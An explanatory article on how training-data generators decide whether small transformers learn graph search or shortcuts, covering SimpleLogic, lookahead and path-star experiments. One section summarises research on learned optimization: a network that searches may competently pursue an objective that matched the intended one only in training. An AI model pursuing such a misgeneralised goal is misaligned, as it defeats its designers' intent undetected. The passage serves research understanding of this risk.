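# How training data decides whether transformers learn to search or learn shortcuts

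## What counts as search and what counts as a shortcut

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. Researchers often train small transformers on path-finding problems to find out whether they can reason over several steps, because a program can generate as many of these problems as training needs and check every answer. Some trained networks search, which means they follow the connections from the start until they reach the goal. This works on any graph within the network's size limits. Others use a shortcut, relying on a cue that happens to accompany the right answer in the training problems, such as how many connections a point has. They fail when the cue no longer holds. Whether a network learns to search or to use a shortcut depends heavily on the training distribution, the random process that generates the problems, including how often each shape,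 size and difficulty occurs.

### Graphs, paths and proofs

A directed graph consists of points, called vertices, and one-way connections between them, called edges. A path is a sequence of vertices in which an edge leads from each vertex to the next, and its length is its number of edges. A path-finding problem gives the edges, a start vertex and a goal vertex. In some experiments the transformer must output the whole path, and in others only the next vertex on it. A few experiments use undirected graphs, whose edges run both ways, and the transformer outputs only whether a path exists between two vertices.

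Simple proofs have the same structure. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*. The task is to prove that Alice can shiver, given that she is a mammal and that five rules hold: if she is a mammal, she has fur; if she has fur, she sheds; if she is a mammal, she is warm-blooded; if she is warm-blooded, she can shiver; and if she is a bird, she is warm-blooded. Each statement about Alice becomes a vertex, and each rule becomes an edge from its condition to its conclusion. The proof is the path from "mammal" through "warm-blooded" to "can shiver", so the correct next step is "Alice is warm-blooded". The step to "has fur" is equally valid, but it leads only to "sheds".

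The translation works because every rule has a single condition. A single edge can't represent a rule such as "if A and B, then C". Experimenters tend to replace the real attributes with invented words so that a language model can't use what it has read about mammals.

### One pass through a transformer

A transformer reads its input as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols, and represents each token as a list of numbers. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) uses three tokens for each edge: the vertex it leaves, the vertex it enters and a marker that ends the edge. The goal and the start come after the last edge. Data generators usually shuffle the edges, so two edges that share a vertex may be far apart in the sequence.

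The network then processes the row in layers. In each layer, an operation called attention computes a set of weights over the other tokens for each token, then adds the weighted sum of their numbers to the token's own numbers. Only attention moves information between tokens, so the network must use it to combine two edges far apart in the row into one longer connection. After the last layer, the network converts the numbers at the final position into a probability for each possible next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

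Because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, a forward pass can combine information about different edges in only a fixed number of rounds. The number of steps it can look ahead can still grow exponentially with the number of layers. Ma and Sojoudi prove that a transformer with *k* layers, for any *k* of at least 3, can look ahead 1 + 2^(*k*−3) steps, which is two steps with three layers, five with five, and seventeen with seven. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist but not that training finds them, which is what most of the experiments examine.

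A network can also write out intermediate steps, a practice known as chain of thought. Each new token joins the input, so the next forward pass can use it. Reaching the answer in a single pass, without written steps, is called implicit reasoning. Chain of thought still relies on implicit reasoning, because the network has to choose each written step in one pass. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up to a Limit* (Huang, Nickell and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the network cannot look far enough ahead to choose well, it goes down a wrong branch and has to backtrack.

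### Lookahead

The difficulty of choosing the next move depends on lookahead, the number of steps one must search from the start to tell the correct move from the wrong ones. Distance to the goal is a more obvious but poor measure of difficulty.

Take a graph with nine vertices and these edges:

- 1→2, 2→3, 3→4, 4→5
- 1→6, 6→7, 7→8
- 9→2

The start is 1 and the goal is 5. The correct next move is 2, and the only alternative is 6, which leads to a dead end at 8. Nothing distinguishes the two branches in the first three steps, after which the search has reached 4 on one branch and 8 on the other.

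Two definitions of lookahead give this graph different values. Saparov and colleagues use the length of the path to the goal or the length of the longest competing path, whichever is smaller. A competing path begins at the same start but shares no later vertex with the goal path. Here the lengths are 4 and 3, so the lookahead is 3. Huang and colleagues instead count the iterations needed to settle the next move by breadth-first search, which visits all vertices one step from the start, then all those two steps away, and so on. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the stopping rule. The search ends when it reaches the goal, or when every vertex on its current frontier descends from the same first move. On the example graph neither happens until the fourth iteration, so the lookahead is 4.

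Small changes to the wrong branch show how the definitions are related.

| Wrong branch | Goal path | Longest competing path | Saparov and colleagues | Breadth-first count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As listed | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| One edge longer | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Cut back to vertex 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Removed | 4 | none | undefined | 1 |

When the branches are separate chains, as here, the two definitions agree if the wrong branch is at least as long as the right one. If it is shorter, the breadth-first count is one higher, because the search needs another iteration to detect that the branch has ended. This happens in Huang and colleagues' illustration, a family tree in which the correct line runs from Bob through Carol and David to Eve and the wrong one runs from Bob through George to Helen. They give its lookahead as 3, while the formula gives 2. The discrepancy hardly affects comparisons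 between the two groups' training data, because both groups start from a correct chain and add wrong chains at least as long.

In the last row of the table, the wrong branch is gone, so vertex 1 has only one outgoing edge and there is no choice to make. The lookahead is 1, and it would still be 1 if the goal were a thousand steps away. A large graph can also require little lookahead. Rameshkumar and colleagues calculate that in the hard portion of NLGraph, a benchmark of graph problems for language models, the average lookahead is at most about 1.8, although every graph there has at least 26 vertices. Those graphs have so many edges that the goal is nearly always one or two steps away.

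### Three ways to get the same answer

Exhaustive search can be breadth-first or depth-first. On the example graph, breadth-first search starts at 1 and visits 2 and 6, then 3 and 7, then 4 and 8, then 5. Tracing the path back from 5 gives 2 as the next move. Depth-first search follows one branch to its end before trying another, so it might visit 6, 7 and 8 before returning to 1 and trying 2. In both methods, each step depends on the one before, which suits a network that writes out its steps but fits badly into a forward pass with six or eight layers.

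Path merging suits the forward pass better. It gives every vertex a reachable set, which contains the vertices reachable from it within a given number of steps, and enlarges all the sets at the same time by joining them. The sets cover one step after one round, two steps after two rounds, and four steps after three. By then the set for vertex 2 contains the goal and the set for vertex 6 does not, so the correct move is to vertex 2. Covering four steps in three rounds saves little, but covering 32 steps would take only six rounds.

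A shortcut can give the right next vertex without following any connections towards the goal. One example is the rule "move to whichever neighbour has more edges". Vertex 2 has three edges, counting the one from 9, and vertex 6 has two, so the rule correctly gives 2. If the goal changes to 8 and the graph stays the same, both kinds of search switch to 6, but the rule still gives 2, which is now wrong.

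Whether such a rule helps during training depends on the generator. If extra edges land on the goal path more often than elsewhere, counting them will be right more often than chance, and training will reinforce it. Saparov and colleagues built a generator, the balanced distribution, specifically to make such cues useless.

The boundary between search and shortcuts is less clear than these three cases suggest. *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* (tilmanr, rusheb and colleagues, 2023), which discusses transformers trained on mazes, places search and heuristics on a continuum. For example, a network might store a long corridor as a single unit and then search over corridors. The researchers expected any search they found to run on top of heuristics like this one. The useful question about a trained network is therefore which graphs its procedure solves correctly, and why it fails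 on the others.

### Why held-out accuracy cannot tell them apart

Researchers usually measure a trained network's accuracy on held-out problems, which come from the same generator as the training problems but were not used in training. This in-distribution test can detect memorization but not a shortcut, because a cue that is reliable in the training problems is equally reliable in the held-out ones. A larger test set helps only if the generator sometimes produces graphs on which the cue fails. If the cue fails on one graph in a million, a test set of ten thousand will most likely contain no such graph.

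*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) trained two-layer transformers on undirected graphs of 20 vertices in which each possible edge occurred with probability 0.08. The network had to output whether a path joins each pair of vertices, and a graph counted as solved only if every pair was correct. Accuracy was almost perfect on held-out graphs from the same generator. It fell to nearly zero on graphs made of two separate chains of ten vertices, and on graphs made of two separate cliques of ten (in a clique, every vertex has an edge to every other). Neither a wide search over training settings nor adding layers helped.

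Their explanation is that the model uses a shortcut based on degree, the number of edges at a vertex. It treats two vertices as connected if both have many edges. This usually works in sparse random graphs, where vertices with many edges mostly end up in the same large cluster. It is useless for two chains, because every vertex has one or two edges whichever chain it belongs to. In two cliques every vertex has nine edges, so the rule wrongly treats vertices in different cliques as connected. The longest path in the chains has nine edges, and Ye and colleagues prove that two layers of a simplified transformer are enough for that distance, so lack of capacity does not explain the failure on the chains.

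Changing the generator, as they did, gives an out-of-distribution test that is easy to run, and a failure like the one on the cliques is hard to explain away. But a genuine search can also fail when the new graphs exceed its reach. Saparov and colleagues trained one network on lookaheads up to 12, and it handled 13 and 14 but nothing larger. They attribute this to merges that joined smaller sets than they could have, which is a limit on the search rather than a sign of a shortcut. Changing the graph size can also introduce tokens or positions that were absent from training, and then the test measures something other than search. Tests are more informative when they keep the size within the training range and change the shape. A pass is also limited evidence, because it covers only the generators tested.

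Inspecting the network avoids part of this problem. Saparov and colleagues set individual attention weights to zero or to a large value and record whether the prediction gets worse. They use the links that matter to reconstruct which facts each layer combined, then compare the result with what path merging would require. The same analysis did not find path merging in an untrained network, which is reassuring because a method that found it in any network would be little use as evidence. Inspection is laborious, and so far the method has worked on small networks. As Saparov and colleagues acknowledge, it also leaves open whether a network that merges paths uses another cue as well on some examples. The two tests work best together, because inspection can show why a procedure fails on examples from a second generator.

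### The link to learned optimization

Researchers are interested in these small networks partly because of a worry about much larger ones. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Behaviour alone does not show whether a network meets this definition, because a network of finely tuned heuristics and a network that searches can act alike in training. They may behave differently in new situations, where heuristics tend to break down while a search can still work competently, possibly towards the wrong objective, since the objective it learned and the one its designers intended "only have to agree on the training data", as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts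 it. Hubinger and colleagues also argue that varied tasks favour search. In their toy model, training has a total effort *P* to spend on *N* kinds of task, and producing a network that can do an amount *x* of searching takes *f*(*x*) of that effort. Each kind of task then benefits by (*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*. As *N* grows, the first term, which comes from tuned heuristics, shrinks towards zero, while the second, which comes from search, does not. They concede that the assumptions are questionable, but the prediction is about training data, and path-finding is one of the few settings where researchers can vary the data and then check what the network learned. However, path-finding networks receive their goal in the input, and one that merges reachable sets does not obviously score candidate plans, so finding search in them is weaker evidence than finding an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues'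 sense would be.

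## One logic task, two ways of sampling it

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022) gives an early example of a large gap between held-out and out-of-distribution accuracy on a logic task. Zhang, Li and colleagues wrote two programs that generate problems for the task, trained a copy of the same network on each program's output, and tested both copies on both kinds of problem. Each copy was nearly perfect on problems from the program it was trained on and much worse on problems from the other. They concluded that the networks had learned shortcuts, and they doubted that anyone could remove every shortcut from the training data.

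### The task

Each problem in the task, SimpleLogic, lists facts, rules and a query, and the network must answer whether the query follows. The rules are like those in the proof that Alice can shiver, except that each may have up to three conditions. In one of the paper's examples, the facts are that Alice is shiny, tender and lonely, and the query is whether she is dull. Three of the more than sixty rules are enough to prove that she is: if shiny, then tame; if tame, then friendly; if friendly, then dull.

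A problem uses between 5 and 30 attributes and at most four rules per attribute. The attributes come from a list of 150 adjectives, whose ordinary meanings don't matter. Depth runs from 0 to 6. The depth of a provable query is the number of successive steps in its shallowest proof, so the example has depth 3. The depth of an unprovable query is roughly how far a search backwards from the query must go before every attempted proof has failed.

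A simple procedure called forward chaining solves all of these problems. It starts from the facts, applies every rule whose conditions all hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until it reaches the query or finds nothing new. If every rule had a single condition, this would be breadth-first search from the facts.

### Why lack of capacity does not explain the failure

The network was a twelve-layer version of BERT, a language model that Google researchers had pretrained on English text. Zhang and colleagues prove that for a BERT with *n* layers, some setting of the weights solves every SimpleLogic problem of up to *n* − 2 steps. Twelve layers are therefore enough for ten steps, and the task needs only six.

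The proof builds the weights by hand. The first layer turns each rule into a record with three places for conditions and one for the conclusion, each holding an attribute and a truth value. Rules with fewer conditions get dummy ones that are always true. In every later layer, attention copies the truth value of each conclusion to the places where the same attribute appears as a condition. The copying is approximate, so a true condition receives a value between 0.8 and 1, and a false one a value between 0 and 0.2. The layer then adds up the three values in each record. The total is at least 2.4 if all three conditions are true and at most 2.2 if any is false, so a threshold between the two marks the conclusion as true exactly when the rule applies. Each of these layers performs one round of forward chaining. Zhang and colleagues programmed this network, and it solved every problem of up to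 ten steps.

A trained BERT that fails on SimpleLogic must therefore have failed to learn a procedure that its architecture can express.

### The two samplers

Drawing uniformly from all possible SimpleLogic problems would make a poor training set. Large problems vastly outnumber small ones, so more than 99.99% of the draws would have 30 attributes and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues used two other methods.

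Rule-priority sampling first randomly chooses how many attributes, rules and facts a problem has, so that the data includes small problems too. It then generates the rules and facts at random, picks a random query and runs forward chaining to find the answer.

Label-priority sampling chooses the answers first. It arranges the attributes in levels and randomly marks each one true or false. Each attribute above the first level gets a rule whose conditions come from the level below and have the same mark as the attribute. The sampler then adds random rules, leaving out any that would derive a false attribute from true ones. The true attributes in the first level become the facts, and the query is again chosen at random.

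Every SimpleLogic problem has some chance of appearing under either method, so neither training set excludes any part of the task. Zhang and colleagues drew equal numbers of problems at each depth and trained one BERT on each set. These are the percentages of correct answers by depth:

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
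| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |

The network trained on rule-priority problems does well on label-priority problems up to about depth 3, then its accuracy drops towards chance. The network trained on label-priority problems already fails on rule-priority problems at depth 1.

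The network's accuracy rises again from depth 3 onwards, probably because the answer to deeper problems is more often "false". *Reasoning in Transformers* (Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson, 2024) repeated the experiment on the published data, and its figures imply that the share of unprovable queries in the rule-priority test set grows from about 20% at depth 0 to 76% at depth 6. Always answering "false" would score 76% on the deepest problems, better than the network's 69.2%, so the recovery is not evidence of reasoning. The replication also confirmed the main result. Accuracy over all depths was about 98.5% when the training and test data came from the same sampler, 84.7% when the network was trained on rule-priority data and tested on label-priority data, and 75.0% in the other direction.

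Mixing the two training sets did not solve the problem. A BERT trained on both was nearly perfect on both, but when Zhang and colleagues changed the label-priority sampler slightly to give queries more alternative proofs, its accuracy was 98.1% at depth 0 and only 55.2% at depth 6.

### Counting rules instead of applying them

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to statistical features, their term for any summary of a problem, such as its number of rules, that correlates with the answer. The number of rules correlates with the answer because of logic itself, since adding a rule can make an unprovable query provable but never the reverse.

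Suppose there are five attributes, A to E, and A is the only fact. With the single rule A→B, two of the five possible queries are provable. Adding B→C and D→E raises the number to three, and adding C→D raises it to five. A random query is therefore more likely to be provable when there are more rules.

A network could exploit this, as an invented example shows. A generator produces 1,000 problems, half with 20 rules and half with 80. The query is provable in 150 of the 500 short problems and 450 of the 500 long ones. A network that answers "true" whenever it counts more than 40 rules is right on 350 short problems and 450 long ones, or 80% overall, without applying any rules. It would also score about 80% on held-out problems from the same generator. If a second generator made the query provable in 225 of the short problems and 275 of the long ones, the same strategy would be right on 275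 problems of each length, or 55% overall.

The real correlation is about as strong as in the first invented generator. In the rule-priority data, the query is provable in 49.9% of the problems with 38 rules and in 92.7% of those with 80. The correlation in the label-priority data has a somewhat different pattern, so a strategy tuned to one set does poorly on the other.

The number of facts is a similar cue, since a fact is in effect a rule without conditions. The branching factor is a less obvious cue. It is the average number of attributes in a rule, counting the conclusion and treating each fact as a rule with one attribute. Rules with more conditions apply less often, so a query is less likely to be provable when the branching factor is high. Cues can also combine, and Zhang and colleagues expect some to be too complicated for a person to think of.

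### Removing one cue

To test whether BERT relied on the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues built a third training set in which half the queries were provable for each number of rules, so that number did not predict whether a query was provable. Discarding the surplus from the existing data would have left few large problems (only 339 of the 2,322 with 80 rules). They therefore generated about ten times as many problems as they needed and selected a set with the original spread of sizes. They balanced the set only up to 80 rules, which covers 90% of the data, because going up to 110 would have required more than a hundred times as many problems.

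The network trained on the original rule-priority data scored 95.5% at depth 6 on its own test set but 88.3% on the rule-balanced one. The rule-balanced problems are apparently somewhat harder, since even the network trained on rule-balanced data scored lower on them (94.4%) than on the original problems (97.0%). This may account for about a third of the first network's drop, so Zhang and colleagues' claim that only reliance on the number of rules can explain the drop is a little too strong.

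Training on the rule-balanced set also improved transfer, raising accuracy on label-priority problems at depth 6 from 57.3% to 68.1%. The cue had therefore hurt transfer, but removing it left most of the gap.

### Can anyone remove them all?

Zhang and colleagues argue that removing every cue this way is infeasible, partly because nobody can list them all and partly because it would take too much computation. If a share *p* of the problems with some feature is provable, the unprovable ones must supply half of the final set, so the generator has to produce at least 1/(2(1 − *p*)) times as many problems as it keeps. Among rule-priority problems with 15 facts, *p* is 0.908 and the factor is about 5.5. Restricting these to a branching factor between 2.65 and 2.75 raises *p* to 0.975 and the factor to 20. Among those that also have 58 rules, *p* is 0.991 and the factor is 55.6. This last factor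 is for a single combination of three known cues, and other combinations may be more lopsided.

This calculation applies to filtering the output of an existing sampler, but a sampler with a different design can avoid much of that filtering. The generator in *To See the Unseen* (2026) resembles rule-priority sampling, except that it picks a provable attribute as the query with probability one half. Suppose a program first fixes the facts and rules, then tosses a coin to choose between a provable and an unprovable query. As long as the problem contains attributes of both kinds, no summary of the facts and rules alone can predict the answer, whether it is the number of rules, the number of facts or the branching factor. Discarding problems afterwards to even out the depths could bring back some of the correlation between these quantities and the answer.

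Cues that involve the query would remain after the coin toss, and these are among the strongest. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (Vompa and Tammet, 2026) reports correlations with the answer in its own rule-priority data, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation was 0.277 for the number of rules and 0.486 for the number of rules that have the query as their conclusion. The higher figure makes sense because each such rule is another possible way to prove the query. This cue is the counterpart in logic tasks of the degree shortcut in graphs.

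Vompa and Tammet also found a cue to the answer in how earlier work balanced problems by depth. That work measured the depth of unprovable queries by backward search. For most of these queries, forward chaining runs out of new facts after a few rounds, so a long forward chain suggests that a query is provable. Vompa and Tammet instead sorted unprovable problems by how many rounds of forward chaining it takes until no new facts appear.

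To weaken the other cues, they paired each problem with a near-copy that has the opposite answer. They made each copy by changing a few rules or facts and compensating for the change elsewhere. This cut the correlation to 0.019 for the number of rules and 0.131 for rules concluding the query. They acknowledge that more complicated cues may remain. For instance, a network might learn to tell the altered problems from the originals and apply a different cue to each.

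### What it took to transfer between samplers

Weakening the cues was not enough to produce reasoning. Vompa and Tammet trained small transformers from scratch to answer rule-priority problems in a single forward pass. When the models were trained only on final answers, adding the opposite-answer pairs lowered accuracy on new rule-priority problems by an average of 27.5 percentage points. They interpret this to mean that a network whose progress depends entirely on cues has nothing to learn from once the cues are gone.

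The pairs helped when the same network also learned to write out proofs. Each training example then contained the direct answer and a step-by-step proof, and the network could not see either one while producing the other. With this joint training, the pairs, and attention in both directions across the problem, an eight-layer network scored 85.7% on label-priority problems of up to six steps, up from 56.8% for the plain version. That is still no better than Zhang and colleagues' BERT, which averaged 88% in the same direction, although the test sets differ. Deeper networks did better still, reaching 99.3% with 24 layers and 100% with 128. Without the written proofs, networks with 16 and 32 layers did no better than those with eight.

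BART, a pretrained language model, still picked up shortcuts when Enström and colleagues trained it to write whole proofs. It scored 75.2% on label-priority problems after training on rule-priority ones, compared with 83.2% after training on the rule-balanced set. The researchers then trained BART to name only the next applicable rule, while an ordinary program applied the rule and updated the facts. This system scored above 99.8% on every combination of training and test set. However, BART no longer has to look ahead in this system, because forward chaining can apply the available rules in any order and the program keeps track of what is known.

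The 2023 conference version of *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* adds that T5, another pretrained language model, failed to generalize across samplers much as BERT did. It concludes, more cautiously than the original version, that training on datasets "might not be sufficient" for learning to reason. The later results fit that wording better than a claim of impossibility, because the networks that succeeded learned from more than problems and answers.

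A generator of training data cannot remove every statistical feature that predicts the correct answer. The answer is a function of the problem, so some sufficiently complicated feature, such as the result of forward chaining, will always predict it. The generator should instead aim to leave no cue that is easier to learn than the search itself. Saparov and colleagues later attempted this with their balanced distribution for graphs, where the possible cues are easier to list.

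## Path-star graphs and the shortcut that next-token training rewards

The cues in SimpleLogic came from the problems themselves, and networks that relied on them still scored well on held-out problems. Training can also create a cue through the way it presents the answers. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a path-finding task in which this happens. The networks they trained on it failed even on held-out problems from the same generator. They attributed the failure to next-token prediction, the standard way of training language models. Later experiments made the task learnable by changing the graphs, the training targets or the problem sizes, but so far only on fairly small graphs.

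### The task

A path-star graph has several equally long arms leaving one start vertex, with the goal at the end of one arm. Two numbers describe it: the number of arms, *D*, and the length of an arm, *M*, which counts the arm's vertices including the start. Here is one with *D* = 4 and *M* = 5:

- 1→2→3→4→5
- 1→6→7→8→9
- 1→10→11→12→13
- 1→14→15→16→17

If the goal is 9, the network should write 1, 6, 7, 8, 9. In the real data the vertices have random numbers and the edges come in random order.

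Only the move from node 1 involves a choice. Because the arms are equally long, a search from the start can't distinguish the right arm from the others until it reaches their ends, so the lookahead is 4. Counting edges doesn't help, since nodes 2, 6, 10 and 14 each have two edges.

Working backwards from the goal is much easier because every vertex except the start has exactly one incoming edge, so there is never a choice to make. The edge into 9 comes from 8, the edge into 8 from 7, and the edge into 7 from 6. Three lookups therefore give the correct first move.

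### How teacher forcing hides the search

Language models normally learn by teacher forcing, which means that the network predicts each token of an answer while seeing the correct earlier tokens. In the example, one answer gives the network four predictions to make:

| Path shown so far | Vertex to predict | Edges leaving the last vertex shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 1, 6 | 7 | 1 |
| 1, 6, 7 | 8 | 1 |
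| 1, 6, 7, 8 | 9 | 1 |

The first prediction requires a search. For the other three, the network only has to find the edge that leaves the last vertex shown and copy the vertex it enters. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The cue here is the correct previous vertex, which the network always sees during training. When it generates a path itself, the previous vertex is its own prediction, which may be wrong.

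Once the network has learned this rule, it gets the last three vertices right without using the goal, so only the first vertex can still train it to search. Suppose it never learns to choose the right arm and picks one of the four at random. On new graphs it still predicts an average of 3.25 vertices out of four correctly under teacher forcing, or 81%. When it writes a whole path, it picks an arm, follows it to the end, and reaches the goal 25% of the time. With *D* arms, it would reach the goal 1/*D* of the time, regardless of how long the arms are or how many graphs it was trained on. If each of the four arms had 21 vertices, accuracy per vertex would be 96%, but accuracy on whole paths would still be 25%.

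On a path-star graph, the network fails at the first move because it never learned how to make that move. This differs from the more familiar objection that small errors accumulate as a model writes. With a 1% chance of error at each of 200 tokens, a model makes at least one mistake about 87% of the time, even though it may have learned each step almost perfectly.

The first vertex alone is not enough to learn from, and Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this is because it depends on the whole search. Suppose the network could carry out each of the three backward lookups in ten ways, only one of which is right. That gives 1,000 combinations, and a network that gets two lookups right and one wrong ends up at an arbitrary vertex and scores no better than chance. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the arm. Training on the other vertices could have rewarded partial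 progress, because finding 8 from the goal takes one lookup and finding 7 takes two, but the cheat makes those lookups unnecessary. The argument assumes that the network has to try combinations more or less blindly, which isn't obviously true when training adjusts all its weights a little at a time.

### What the first experiments found

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small GPT-style transformer from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2 large, and Mamba, a non-transformer language model. Each training set had 200,000 graphs with a fixed number and length of arms, and vertex numbers drawn from 100 possibilities. All the models reached perfect accuracy on the training graphs, presumably by memorizing first moves, but only about 1/*D* accuracy on new graphs. For the models that needed less compute, training for up to 500 passes through the data did not help.

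To check whether the networks were using the cheat, the researchers gave them a random neighbour of the start as the first vertex. The networks then followed that arm to its end nearly 100% of the time, wherever the goal was. The exceptions were graphs with many arms, which were hard to train on.

They then tried training without a teacher. They replaced the correct earlier vertices in the input with copies of one meaningless token, so the network had to work out the entire path from the problem. Most networks couldn't fit even the training graphs, but some of those that could also solved new graphs. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, counts five successes in 15 settings. These include GPT-2 large on graphs with two, three and four arms, but not five. Where Bachmann and Nagarajan tracked each vertex separately, accuracy rose first for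 those nearest the goal, as one would expect if the network were learning to work backwards.

Even networks trained from scratch learned the task easily when asked for the path in reverse order, from the goal to the start. This is weaker evidence about search than it looks, because the network can find each vertex by looking up one edge from the vertex it just wrote. It never has to chain several lookups in a single forward pass.

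### Too few samples and scrambled edges

Frydenlund repeated the experiment with smaller transformers, 2 million training graphs, arms of five vertices and 11 runs per setting. Every run failed, for every number of arms from two to five. Training the network to output only the first vertex also failed. The cheat therefore does its harm indirectly, by removing the help that the later vertices could have given.

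Part of the trouble was overfitting, where a network fits its training examples through coincidences that don't hold elsewhere. With |*V*| possible vertex numbers, Frydenlund calculates the number of possible problems as

|*V*|! / (|*V*| − *D*(*M* − 1) − 1)! × *D*

For two arms of five vertices and 100 numbers, this is about 1.4 × 10^18. A training set of 2 million examples will almost never contain the same graph with two different goals, so nothing in the data shows that the goal token decides the answer. The network can instead fit the training data using any chance association between a vertex number and the right first move. To fix this, Frydenlund added copies of each graph with a different goal. This stopped the overfitting in decoders trained on graphs with three or more arms, but they still chose arms at random.

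The order of the edges also mattered. In a decoder, the design behind most language models, each token can draw information only from tokens before it. When Frydenlund kept the edges of each arm together and put the start and goal before the graph, decoders learned the task in every run, but they could have done so without searching, because the right first vertex was then always a fixed number of places before the goal. Encoders, in which information flows in both directions, did learn the task with scrambled edges. A large encoder, trained with random parts of the answer hidden and with the extra copies of each graph, succeeded in 43 of 44 runs. A hybrid with an encoder for the problem and a decoder for the answer learned the task in a few runs under ordinary teacher forcing, so teacher forcing does not make it impossible.

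### Nine vertices and unlimited data

*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) removed the shortage of data by generating new problems throughout training, 100 million per run, and using only as many vertex numbers as vertices. For two arms of five vertices, a graph of nine vertices in total, the formula above gives 725,760 possible problems. Each appeared more than a hundred times on average, usually with its edges in a different order, so chance associations could not persist. The decoder had eight layers, enough to do one lookup per layer. It still failed in all five runs, as it did with every other size tried, up to five arms of seven vertices. A shortage of samples makes the task harder, but it is not why ordinary training fails.

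Frydenlund then found several changes that let a decoder learn the task:

- **Ordered edges.** The edges of each arm appear in order, though with edges of other arms in between. With fully scrambled edges, a decoder needs one rule for when 6→7 comes before 7→8 and another for when it comes after.
- **Masking.** Training hides parts of the answer shown to the network, or replaces them with random vertices.
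- **Ranking future vertices.** At every step the network must also score all the remaining vertices of the path, in order, above the rest of the graph.
- **Split trees.** Most training graphs have further forks on the way to the goal, while the test graphs are still path-stars.
- **Random goals.** In training, the goal may be any vertex on the arm other than the start.
- **Mixed lengths.** The length of the arms varies from one training problem to the next.

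All but the ranking use standard next-token prediction. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended with more than 95% of paths correct, for two, three, four and five arms, in that order. A dash marks sizes that Frydenlund did not try, usually because smaller ones had already failed.

| Change | *M* = 5 | *M* = 7 | *M* = 9 | *M* = 12 | *M* = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | – | – | – |
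| Ordered edges | 100, 100, 100, 60 | 100, 60, 0, 0 | 40, 0, –, – | 0, 0, –, – | – |
| Masking (hiding and replacing) | 80, 80, 100, 80 | 100, 100, 0, 0 | 60, 80, –, – | 20, 0, –, – | – |
| Ranking future vertices | 100, 100, 100, 80 | 100, 100, 80, 60 | 100, 100, 100, 60 | 100, 100, 60, 0 | 60, 0, –, – |
| Split trees | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 60, 100, 20, 60 | 80, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, –, –, – |
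| Random goals | 100, 100, 80, 40 | 100, 80, 20, 40 | – | – | – |
| Mixed lengths, from 2 to *M* | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 60, 20, 0, 0 | 40, 20, 0, 0 | 0, –, –, – | – |

Every method that Frydenlund pushed far enough stopped working. Ranking got furthest, failing with five arms of 12 vertices and three arms of 15. Masking failed with four arms of seven, although a version that hid vertices without replacing any succeeded in one of five runs there and in two of five with five arms. Split trees failed with three arms of nine and two arms of 12. Mixed lengths failed with four arms once the lengths went up to seven, and with two arms once they went up to 12.

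Networks sometimes learned something even where the success rate is zero. All five ranking runs on graphs with five arms of 12 vertices were well above chance when training stopped, and might have succeeded with more time. Success also varied a lot between runs that differed only in their random seed, so the percentages are rough, with only five runs per setting.

### Why shorter problems help

Mixing lengths varies how hard the first vertex is to find, but it does not prevent the cheat. Every later vertex is still a one-edge lookup, so only the first teaches search. When the arms have two vertices, the goal is itself the correct first move. With three vertices the network needs one backward lookup, with four it needs two, and with five it needs three. A network that has learned to go back two steps has to add only one more, so it gets the partial credit that was missing from the original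 task.

The other remedies provide similar steps. Random goals put the goal closer to the start in some problems. Masking creates shorter searches within a single answer. If training hides 6 and 7 in the example, the network can find 8 by going back one step from the goal, and if it hides only 6, the network can find 7 by going back two. Varying the number of arms creates no shorter searches, and on its own it failed in every run. Adding it to mixed lengths also did little to help. With lengths from two to nine, three runs in five succeeded when graphs had two or three arms, one in five with up to four, and none with up to five.

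Frydenlund concludes that a network must have such easier subtasks to learn from, and that preventing the cheat is unnecessary. The results support the second claim better than the first. Ordering the edges creates no easier subtasks, but decoders given ordered edges still learned graphs of a single fixed size, with up to five arms of five vertices. This also counts against a strict reading of Bachmann and Nagarajan's exponential argument, because those decoders also had only the first vertex to learn from. Adding easier subtasks seems to be one way to make a hard step learnable, and making the step itself easier is another.

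A further experiment separates following an arm from choosing one. Before writing the path, the network had to list every arm's first vertex together with its last, which doesn't require deciding which arm to take. The networks learned to identify the first and last vertices and to put one of the two sets in numerical order, but in 76 of 80 runs they couldn't match each first vertex with its own last one. The hard part seems to be the chain of lookups needed to follow an arm. Frydenlund takes this to mean that the task has little to do with planning, although working out where each option leads is usually a large part of planning.

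### Training targets beyond the next vertex

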